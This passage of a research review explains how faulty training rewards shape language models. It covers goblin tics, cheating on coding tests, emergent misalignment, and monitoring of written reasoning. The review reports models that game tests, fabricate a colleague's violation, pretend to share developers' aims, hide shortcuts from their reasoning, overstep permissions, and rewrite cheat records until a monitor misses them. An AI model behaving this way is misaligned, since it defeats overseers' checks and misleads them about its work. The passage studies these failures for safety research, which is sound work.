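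Training on other prompts can also counteract a wrong reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. When the grader accepted an answer on one problem, that answer became more likely on the others too, and when the grader rejected it, it became less likely. When every problem had its own wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, the share ended at 16% on average, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the result depended on the learning rate. In a version with separate parameters for each problem, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

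On this account, a habit rewarded under only one prompt should often fade. The goblins may have persisted for two reasons. First, the size of each push depends on how often the model gives the answer under that prompt, so a simplified version of Li and colleagues' theory weights each prompt by this frequency to predict whether an answer spreads. Nerdy was a small part of ChatGPT's traffic but the source of two-thirds of its goblins. If training had a similar mix, most of the push on the word came from the prompt where it was rewarded. Second, a helpful answer with a goblin in it probably still earned almost the full reward under the other prompts, whereas a wrong product earns nothing on a problem where it is rejected.

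Goblin mentions were spread less evenly in real conversations than in the training samples. OpenAI published a chart of the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The values here come from Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
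| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Slight fall |

These percentages would be similar if one shared change accounted for all of them. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The chart compares two released models used by different groups of people, while the other measurement follows samples during training, so the two need not agree. Instructions to be efficient or professional may also suppress a joke that the model would otherwise make. Still, the chart suggests that the habit spread mainly to settings where it suited the tone.

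The parallel rise in training is good but not conclusive evidence of transfer, because some other reward, active under all prompts, might also have favoured creatures. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was responsible, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### From one model to the next

The second path is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Companies often take these examples from their own models' outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in a model's answers, some of those answers become training examples, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

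Unlike reinforcement learning, this stage has no negative advantages, and the model learns to imitate everything in an example, including its verbal tics. Copying alone would roughly preserve a habit, so the habit spreads only if something favours it. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers mention goblins. If its successor learns from a random sample of all the answers, the rate stays at about 0.1%. But if engineers keep high-scoring answers, and an answer that mentions goblins is twice as likely to be kept, the rate nearly doubles with each generation and reaches about 3% after five. OpenAI has not said how it chose its examples.

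This path helps explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with that personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The post leaves open whether the Nerdy reward was still active during that training. If it was, old examples were not the only source.

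An experiment modelled on the case suggests that the two paths can reinforce each other. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins. When they trained only under particular personas, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training persona and 0.4% under other prompts, so a habit learned under one prompt doesn't automatically spread to others.

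The result changed when the researchers first trained a model on goblin answers with no special instructions. That alone brought the rate under the other prompts to 46.4%. Training under a persona then raised it to 68.0%, although the same training had hardly affected the other prompts in a fresh model. If GPT-5.4 had inherited a tendency to mention goblins from its predecessors, further training under the Nerdy prompt could have increased it under other prompts in the same way. However, the experiment used imitation instead of rewards, and every training example contained a goblin, so it shows what can happen without reconstructing OpenAI's training.

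### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Even if the model itself had not changed, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, assuming Nerdy's former users then saw them as often as everyone else did. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

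These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people found this instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and the resulting discussion seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation.

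GPT-5.5's weights still contain the habit, so for that model it is fair of PC Gamer to call the instruction a "band aid solution" that left the root cause alone. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. But PC Gamer overlooked the other two repairs, which address the cause in later models. A better objection is that the post reports no results from a model trained after those repairs. Filtering by word can also miss a related tic that nobody has listed yet, and it can discard legitimate text about trolls or pigeons.

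Zhao and colleagues tested a way to limit the habit's spread to other prompts. They added a KL penalty that penalized the model for changing its answers when it had no special instructions, but not when it had the training prompt. For training, they used the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit spread widely without the penalty. With the penalty, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in a Qwen model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in a Llama model. Both models still mentioned goblins in more than 60% of answers under the training prompt.

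### How common the goblins were

OpenAI published only shares and relative changes, so its figures don't show how often goblins appeared. A rise of 175% could be from 1 to 2.75 answers per 100,000 or from 1 to 2.75 per 100, and only the second would be obvious to an ordinary user. The user who complained about GPT-5.4 reported seeing the word in over half of their conversations. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, asked five GPT models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, both from older models.

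The author took this as evidence against a training artefact, because they expected such an artefact to show up in simple tests. OpenAI's account suggests that training did cause the habit. A habit that depends heavily on tone and instructions can be common in some conversations and almost absent from a short, neutral test.

It is also unclear how much each path contributed. The samples without the Nerdy prompt suggest that shared weights were enough to spread the habit within one training run, and a later model's fine-tuning data included goblins that it could copy. To compare the two effects, OpenAI would have to train four versions of a model, one with both the Nerdy reward and the creature examples, one with neither, and two with only one of them.

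### A habit that anyone could count

OpenAI investigated mostly by counting two words, which it could do by personality, model version and stage of training. It could also sort answers by whether they mentioned goblins. A May 2026 essay, *The goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed the habit only because a text search could find it. It lists changes that would be harder to spot, such as a bias in formatting, poorly calibrated confidence and a shift in how often a model uses its tools. It also suggests that the effects of rewards spread from one condition to others much more often than anyone notices. That is plausible, but the essay gives no count, and the goblin case alone can't show how often this happens.

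OpenAI could use the same paired comparison on a less visible habit, but a program or a person would have to judge which answers showed the habit, and some of those judgements would be wrong. Someone would also have to suspect the habit first, as the safety researcher did with the goblins.

Harmful habits can spread in the same way. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that we are "lucky if it's goblins" and not something like information on chemical weapons. Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, any behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, and fine-tuning can copy any behaviour in its examples. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests later misbehaved in other situations, which a search for a single word would not have detected.

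## Coding tests that reward cheating

Companies train a language model to program by running automated tests on its code and rewarding it when the tests pass. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing these tests as a proxy for working code, just as users' ratings are a proxy for a helpful conversation. In Zhang's study, weak tests mostly rewarded genuine attempts that had bugs. But a model can also pass without attempting the problem. It can recognise the test inputs and return stored answers, end the program before the checks run, or tamper with the testing software. A trick that stops the checks works on every problem, so it can spread from one problem to others, like the phrase "Thought Process:", especially when the problems are hard.

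In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a programming task that let them measure the proxy reward (whether the tests passed) separately from the true reward (whether the answer was mathematically correct). Their models learned to cheat from the example answers they imitated before reinforcement learning, even when only 1% of those answers contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common and spread it beyond the original task.

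Released models cheat too. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at problems in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. Rogero's survey also includes a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer intended.

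### What Anthropic's models learned besides cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier that year in models trained to imitate examples of insecure code.

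Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, and they describe the original design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave the model information about ways to cheat, either by continuing its pretraining on invented documents that described the cheats or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the cheats worked.

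Once the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it six tests for misconduct beyond cheating. In some, they asked it general questions or questions about its goals. In others, they placed it in a made-up situation and recorded, for example, whether it would cooperate with a malicious user or frame a colleague.

Misconduct increased on all six tests. The model became more deceptive and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. It also interfered with safety work in some tests. According to Rogero, later training on human preferences removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who only chatted with the model could have thought the misconduct was gone.

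This other behaviour earned no reward from the tests. In the earlier cases, the policy learned whatever the faulty reward favoured, such as circling in a lagoon or writing "python". Here the faulty reward favoured one kind of cheating, but the updates that made that cheating more common also changed the model in other ways.

### Why permission might matter

The proposed explanation is that the model learns what kind of agent it is from what it is rewarded for. Its pretraining text describes many kinds of people, and those who cheat in one setting often lie in others. If the model has learned to associate a cheat with dishonesty, rewarding that cheat may strengthen dishonest behaviour in general. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, compares this to inferring a role.

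Some invented numbers show how permission could change that inference. Suppose that 1% of programmers are dishonest, and that on a given task a dishonest one cheats 80% of the time and an honest one 2%. If we see a programmer cheat, Bayes' rule raises the probability that this programmer is dishonest from 1% to 29%:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29

If the instructions say that cheating is fine, and honest programmers therefore cheat 70% of the time, the same calculation gives only 1.1%, so cheating is almost no evidence about a programmer's character. If the explanation is right, permission should weaken the link between cheating and other misconduct in much the same way during training, although training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule.

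MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Since the tests rewarded cheating in both cases, the difference must have come from what the model was told about it.

The researchers also reduced the misconduct by preventing the cheating and adding more varied safety training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which repeated the test with an open model, reports that permission was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

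### Permission in the prompt and in earlier training

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered so that correct programs failed. Only cheating could earn a reward, and the prompt gave hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misconduct score, an average of ten measures, rose as they learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat.

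They then tried giving the permission in advance, which could help if a developer doesn't control the later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating.

The advance permission didn't reduce misconduct. The four models that learned to cheat after reading these documents had misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five models that had received no permission of either kind. If the documents had made no difference, the four highest scores would all fall in the first group only once in 126 times. The documents alone had made the model behave worse on one of the measures before reinforcement learning began, but the gap between the groups remained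 when the researchers left that measure out.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and misconduct. They also trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views once it learned to cheat. This fits the idea that a model that learns to cheat also picks up the traits it associates with cheating. They conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. In both experiments the model seemed to have accepted the documents' message, so what it said about cheating was a poor predictor of how further training would change it.

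### Replications with weaker effects

Golechha and colleagues found much less misconduct beyond the cheating itself. They trained four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, on programming-contest problems that allowed three ways to cheat. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. Even in the runs with the clearest misconduct, the average misconduct rate over the six tests was only 4.0% to 6.4%.

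When documents described the cheats instead, only the Olmo models learned to use them. The table shows how much of their misconduct came from the test where they could frame a colleague.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
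| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In that test, the model is a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules. It can fabricate a violation. The 65% rate is alarming, but it is stronger evidence of a readiness to misbehave in this one situation than of a general change of character. The increase was also less certain for the 7B model than for the 32B model, because a 7B model that could not cheat during training also became slightly more prone to misconduct.

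Golechha and colleagues also tested the effect of permission to cheat by training Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt. The model learned to cheat with all six, and misconduct on two of the tests was highest with prompts that allowed or encouraged cheating. That contradicts Anthropic's result, but the rates were low and uncertain. When a reader asked, they agreed that it was hard to conclude much from the experiment. Jose and Stastny's replication is better evidence about permission because their models misbehaved enough without permission for a reduction to be visible.

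Another replication found almost no wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of coding task that the models could pass by cheating. They gave the models no documents or hints about the cheats, but both discovered them during training. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. Their misconduct scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, though Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training.

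Yudelson and Ivanov tried to cause wider misconduct by forbidding cheating instead of permitting it. Partway through training, they told the model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. If cheating despite such a strong instruction marked the model as dishonest, its wider misconduct should have increased. The model briefly cheated less, then resumed cheating without mentioning the instruction, and its scores for wider misconduct hardly changed.

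### What could explain the disagreement

Both of the models that Yudelson and Ivanov used became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate examples, so they are capable of this kind of spread. The difference may therefore lie in how a model learns to cheat. If it learns from documents that describe several tricks as "reward hacking", it may treat them as a single trait, which it could then link to a malicious character. A model that discovers many different tricks by itself may instead learn them as separate techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov think this is what happened to their models, which often tried one familiar exploit on a new task and gave up if it failed. But they admit that their training may have been too short or too narrow for a more general disposition to develop.

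Jose and Stastny's results limit this explanation, because their Llama models misbehaved after learning to cheat from hints in the prompt, without any documents. But their prompt offered only a few tricks, so the variety of the cheats could still matter. The choice of model probably matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating with reinforcement learning. In their imitation experiments, the tendency to cheat spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in GPT-OSS than in Qwen 3.

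The disagreement also matters for judging how realistic Anthropic's experiment was. The coding tasks came from real training, but the researchers reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the cheats without prompts or documents about reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues defend the documents as realistic because such text could easily enter a model's pretraining data. But the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such increase.

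The tests of misconduct also have problems. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders, which worked well for Claude, sometimes marked gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misconduct, so they wrote stricter rules. They also found signs that a misaligned model behaved better when told it was being evaluated, though they tested only two models and aren't confident in this effect. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce wider misconduct this way failed and were never published. If so, the published results overstate how reliably the effect occurs.

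In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it deliberately produced misaligned models in this study, but that small changes to its normal training did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. It adds that the result may not carry over to Mythos Preview, because the study used much less capable models from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.

Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to wider misconduct, but does not always do so. Giving the model permission to cheat has worked as a remedy in the two experiments where the misconduct was strong enough to test it properly.

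### Using permission as a remedy

Giving the model permission to cheat doesn't fix the reward, so the model still learns to cheat and its programs may still fail to do what the user wants. But developers can give this permission without knowing which of their tests are faulty. Anthropic uses it for Mythos Preview as a backup to other checks. The company looks for loopholes in its tasks before training and monitors the model's attempts during training. It found and fixed many faults this way, but not all of them.

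Permitting a cheat in the prompt can also interfere with monitoring. Anthropic tested a main component of its monitor on a set of realistic cheats. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that they would have raised a serious alarm in training. It failed to flag one of the others because the prompt had described that cheat as permissible.

Permission also doesn't always remove the misconduct completely. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026), which describes how common remedies can hide misconduct that certain triggers still bring out. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests might therefore misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Rogero also notes that researchers don't yet understand well why permission works.

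### A penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer might try to discourage cheating by penalising any reasoning that mentions it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

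Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs of a shortcut aren't the same as confirmed shortcuts, but it shows how the 61% fall could mislead someone who counted only words. The model may also have mentioned its remaining shortcuts more briefly or in different terms.

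An invented example shows how the penalty affects the updates. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts are honest, and half of those pass the tests. Another 35% take a shortcut and mention it in the reasoning, and 5% take one without mentioning it. All the attempts that take shortcuts pass the tests. The table gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt under three rewards, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

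| Reward | Honest attempt | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing the tests | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| The same, minus 0.6 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| The same, minus 0.6 for any shortcut | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces open and silent shortcuts equally. Penalizing the reasoning makes open shortcuts rarer, which looks like success, but it raises the advantage of silent ones from 0.30 to 0.51. Penalizing every shortcut would discourage both kinds, but that requires a reliable way to detect them in the code. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, the penalty on the reasoning has a systematic error because it misses any shortcut the model doesn't mention, and the model can learn to trigger that error by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning.

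In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a single small comparison. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which the reward for passing tests might have produced anyway.

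The loss matters because developers use written reasoning to find cheating that is hard to see in the code. A monitor that relied only on open mentions would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of Google's run and more than one in three at the end.

Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* studies models that are penalized for using certain words in the final answer but not in the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it. Reasoning that avoids a word tends to lead to an answer that also avoids it. Training applies the reward to the whole response, so it can teach the model to avoid the penalized words in its reasoning too.

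A KL penalty might have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of Olmo 7B that cheated at similar rates. The model trained with the penalty much more often wrote reasoning that didn't match its actions, such as working on an honest solution and then cheating. This may be because the starting model would seldom write about cheating, so the penalty discourages the policy from doing so. The penalty also applies to the cheat itself, but it is smaller for a short trick at the end than for a long discussion of it. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that two runs are too few to establish the effect.

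Anthropic took a different approach when early versions of Mythos Preview overstepped their permissions during internal use. It added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for completing the work. If overstepping earns nothing, training doesn't encourage a model to do it covertly. In the invented example, this would mean removing the 1 for passing, so a silent shortcut would earn no more than an honest attempt. This approach works for tasks meant only to teach restraint, but a model can't learn to program from them.

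### Reasoning that the reward code could see

Anthropic's risk report discloses that something similar may have happened in training Mythos Preview, a model that people later used. In about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

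Reward code with access to the model's reasoning did not necessarily penalise it. If the code checked only whether a spreadsheet contained the right number, this access would have made no difference to the reward. If a language model graded the whole response, it might have given lower scores to attempts that openly discussed cheating, even without instructions to do so. The model being trained could then have learned to leave such remarks out, and because it uses the same weights for every task, the habit could have spread beyond the affected 8%.

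Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to keep secrets. The disclosure includes no comparison run like Google's, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Another experiment in the report suggests why developers avoid using monitors as rewards. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating to make them harder for its training monitor to detect. After a single attempt, the monitor still detected every cheat often enough to raise a serious alarm. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer detected about 40% of the cheats that often. Reinforcement learning against the monitor would also give a model many attempts with feedback, but the feedback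 would be a score instead of the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't train its models against this monitor.

Before training begins, engineers can check whether the model's written reasoning is accidentally exposed to the reward code. They can change only the reasoning in stored responses and rerun the reward code. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

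## What the cases share and where they differ

The faulty rewards in the earlier cases range from points in a boat race to a penalty on written reasoning. The table compares the main ones. A behaviour "spread" if it also appeared on questions or in settings other than those where it first earned a reward.

| Case | What was wrong with the reward | Could the policy produce the rewarded mistake? | What it learned | Did that spread? | How people noticed |
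|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Points for targets, not for progress | Yes | To circle in a lagoon | Not tested | From the way it drove |
| Learned reward models | Some answers scored too high | Yes, more often as it changed | To write overrated answers | Across prompts | A larger reward model scored the answers |
| GPT-2 bug | Reversed sign | Yes | To write explicit text | To innocent excerpts | By reading the text after the run |
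| Randomly flipped grades | Errors unrelated to the answer | No | The task, more slowly | Nothing to spread | The errors were deliberate |
| Random maths rewards | A coin toss | No | To use code more often (Qwen) | Across maths problems | The rewards were random on purpose |
| Keyword "python" | Any answer with the word passed | Yes | To write fake programs | To nearly all problems | A correct grader scored the same answers |
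| "Thought Process:" | The judge accepted an empty opening | Yes | To write only the opening | To nearly all questions | Answers became very short |
| Weak Python tests | Some wrong programs passed | Only one problem at a time | To program slightly better | No | Stricter tests |
| GPT-4o update | Probably too much weight on user approval | Yes | To flatter | Across topics | Users complained |
| Goblins | Higher scores for answers with creature words | Yes | To use goblin metaphors | To other personalities and later models | Complaints, then word counts |
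| Anthropic's coding study | The model could cheat the tests | Yes, once it knew how | To cheat | To other misconduct, in some models | Separate tests of misconduct |
| Google's reasoning penalty | Missed shortcuts that the model didn't mention | Yes | To mention shortcuts less | Not reported | By comparing reasoning with solutions |

In nearly every case where a behavior could earn the policy undeserved reward, the policy learned to do it more often. When the grading errors were random, there was no such behavior to learn.

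The weak Python tests fall in between, because a wrong program that passed the tests usually did so for only one problem. Egashira and colleagues report a similar result from a side experiment in which the grader accepted certain wrong answers but the model could hardly exploit the error. Training was slower than with a correct grader, much as it is with random errors.

Most of the harmful errors rewarded answers that didn't deserve it, rather than failing to reward answers that did. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with graders that err towards acceptance, while an exact grader also scored every answer. In every repeat, training with one of these faulty graders led to a lower true reward than training with the exact grader, and the difference was significant in most repeats. The model exploited a second, differently built grader even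 more.

People could not detect any of these errors from the training reward, because it can rise just as it would in a successful run. They had to read the outputs or measure something else.

### Which wrong scores matter

Shang and colleagues classify wrong scores as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the growth of the true reward. They base this classification on the rule that an answer's push is its probability times its advantage.

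A wrong score for an answer is benign if the policy almost never gives that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the effect is negligible even if every update takes all possible answers into account, so rare sampling is not the only reason.

How rare the answer must be depends on the length of training. Imagine two copies of a policy, one trained on the true reward and the other on a proxy that misjudges a few answers. The probabilities that the two copies give to any set of answers differ by at most ε up to time T if the misjudged answers together start with a probability of no more than

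2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error in a score, and B is the length of the longest vector describing an answer in this model. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in a million when T = 1 and one in 24 billion when T = 2. The guarantee is conservative, so more common errors may also be harmless. But an answer rare enough to ignore in a short run may matter in a longer one.

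Too low a score is also usually benign if the answer was already below average. If the policy's average reward is 0.4 and a poor answer gets 0 instead of the correct 0.2, its advantage is negative either way. With exact updates, the average proxy reward never falls during training, so the answer stays below average. The exception is a very good answer that is scored below average, because training then makes it less likely when it should become more likely.

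The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm. If the policy gives that answer often, training may reinforce it for a long time before the policy shifts to better ones.

### How a mediocre answer can hold up training

The same delay can occur when every score is correct. Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad answers 1% of the time. The true scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one, as in a simulation by Shang and colleagues.

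| Answer | Probability | Push with the true scores | Push if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With the true scores, the best answer has the largest advantage, 1.62 compared with 1.42 for the mediocre answer. But the mediocre answer is twenty times as likely, so its push is more than 17 times as large. The mediocre answer gains probability so quickly that the best answer becomes rarer at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a lower probability than it started with, so training nearly stalls.

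If the grader mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues call this error beneficial and prove that it can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The result depends on how similar the answers are. The mediocre answer need not be an obstacle if a push on it also makes the best answer more likely, but if the push has the opposite effect, the policy may never reach the best answer.

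Partial credit raises the same problem in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on instructions with two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement the answer met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the stricter reward taught both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

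The stricter reward can't work if the model never meets both requirements by chance. In some of the experiments, partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers a single question, so it can't describe how a habit such as mentioning goblins spreads from one prompt to another. It also assumes a linear softmax policy, in which an answer's raw score is a linear function of the weights, whereas a neural network's scores depend on its weights in a much more complex way.

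A third assumption is that each update follows the exact average push over all answers, whereas real training estimates that average from samples. This assumption may matter less than the others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a theory with the same assumption and tests it with ordinary GRPO. In one set of five runs, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and every run showed the same pattern. Each run sampled only 320 answers. The change may have been this fast because about 39% of answers were already wrong but accepted at the start.

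Shang and colleagues also used their theory to evaluate reward models. Developers usually rely on *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. This measure treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful. The researchers tried a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training would make those answers rarer anyway.

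They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted better which reward models would produce the largest gains. But no version of ranking accuracy correlated above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, so errors on rare answers are probably not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts so poorly.

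### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

According to Shang and colleagues, many wrong scores do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this. The paper defines a proxy as *hackable* if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

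One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom looks safer, because if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on this proxy but lower on the true reward.

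This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, both rewards are 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, the true reward rises to 1.9 but the proxy falls to 0.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Language models are also random policies, and training changes their probabilities by small amounts.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Karwowski and colleagues' picture of rewards as directions helps explain why. Unless two rewards point the same way, some small change in how often a policy takes each action will raise one and lower the other. A proxy made by adding Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based bonuses to the true reward meets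 the first condition. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. If only a finite list of policies is considered, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that meets neither condition.

Both results hold because they answer different questions. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any worse policy has a higher proxy reward, without assuming anything about the path training takes. Shang and colleagues ask where training leads from a particular starting policy.

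How long a policy takes to exploit a wrong reward can depend heavily on how likely the wrong answer is at the start. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, a correct one that earns 1 and a wrong one that mistakenly earns 2. This proxy is hackable, and exact updates will eventually make the wrong answer dominant. With a step size of 0.01, the wrong answer reaches a probability of 50% after about 660 updates if it starts at 10%, about 5,400 if it starts at 1%, and about 50 million if it starts at one in a million. Most training runs would end long before 50 million updates.

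An error that is harmless for one policy can therefore be harmful for another, so a designer who tests a reward on one model can't assume it will be safe for the next. A hint in the prompt, or a few example answers that contain the mistake, as in Khalifa and Khan's experiment, can raise the mistake's starting probability without changing the reward.

### How large the loss can be

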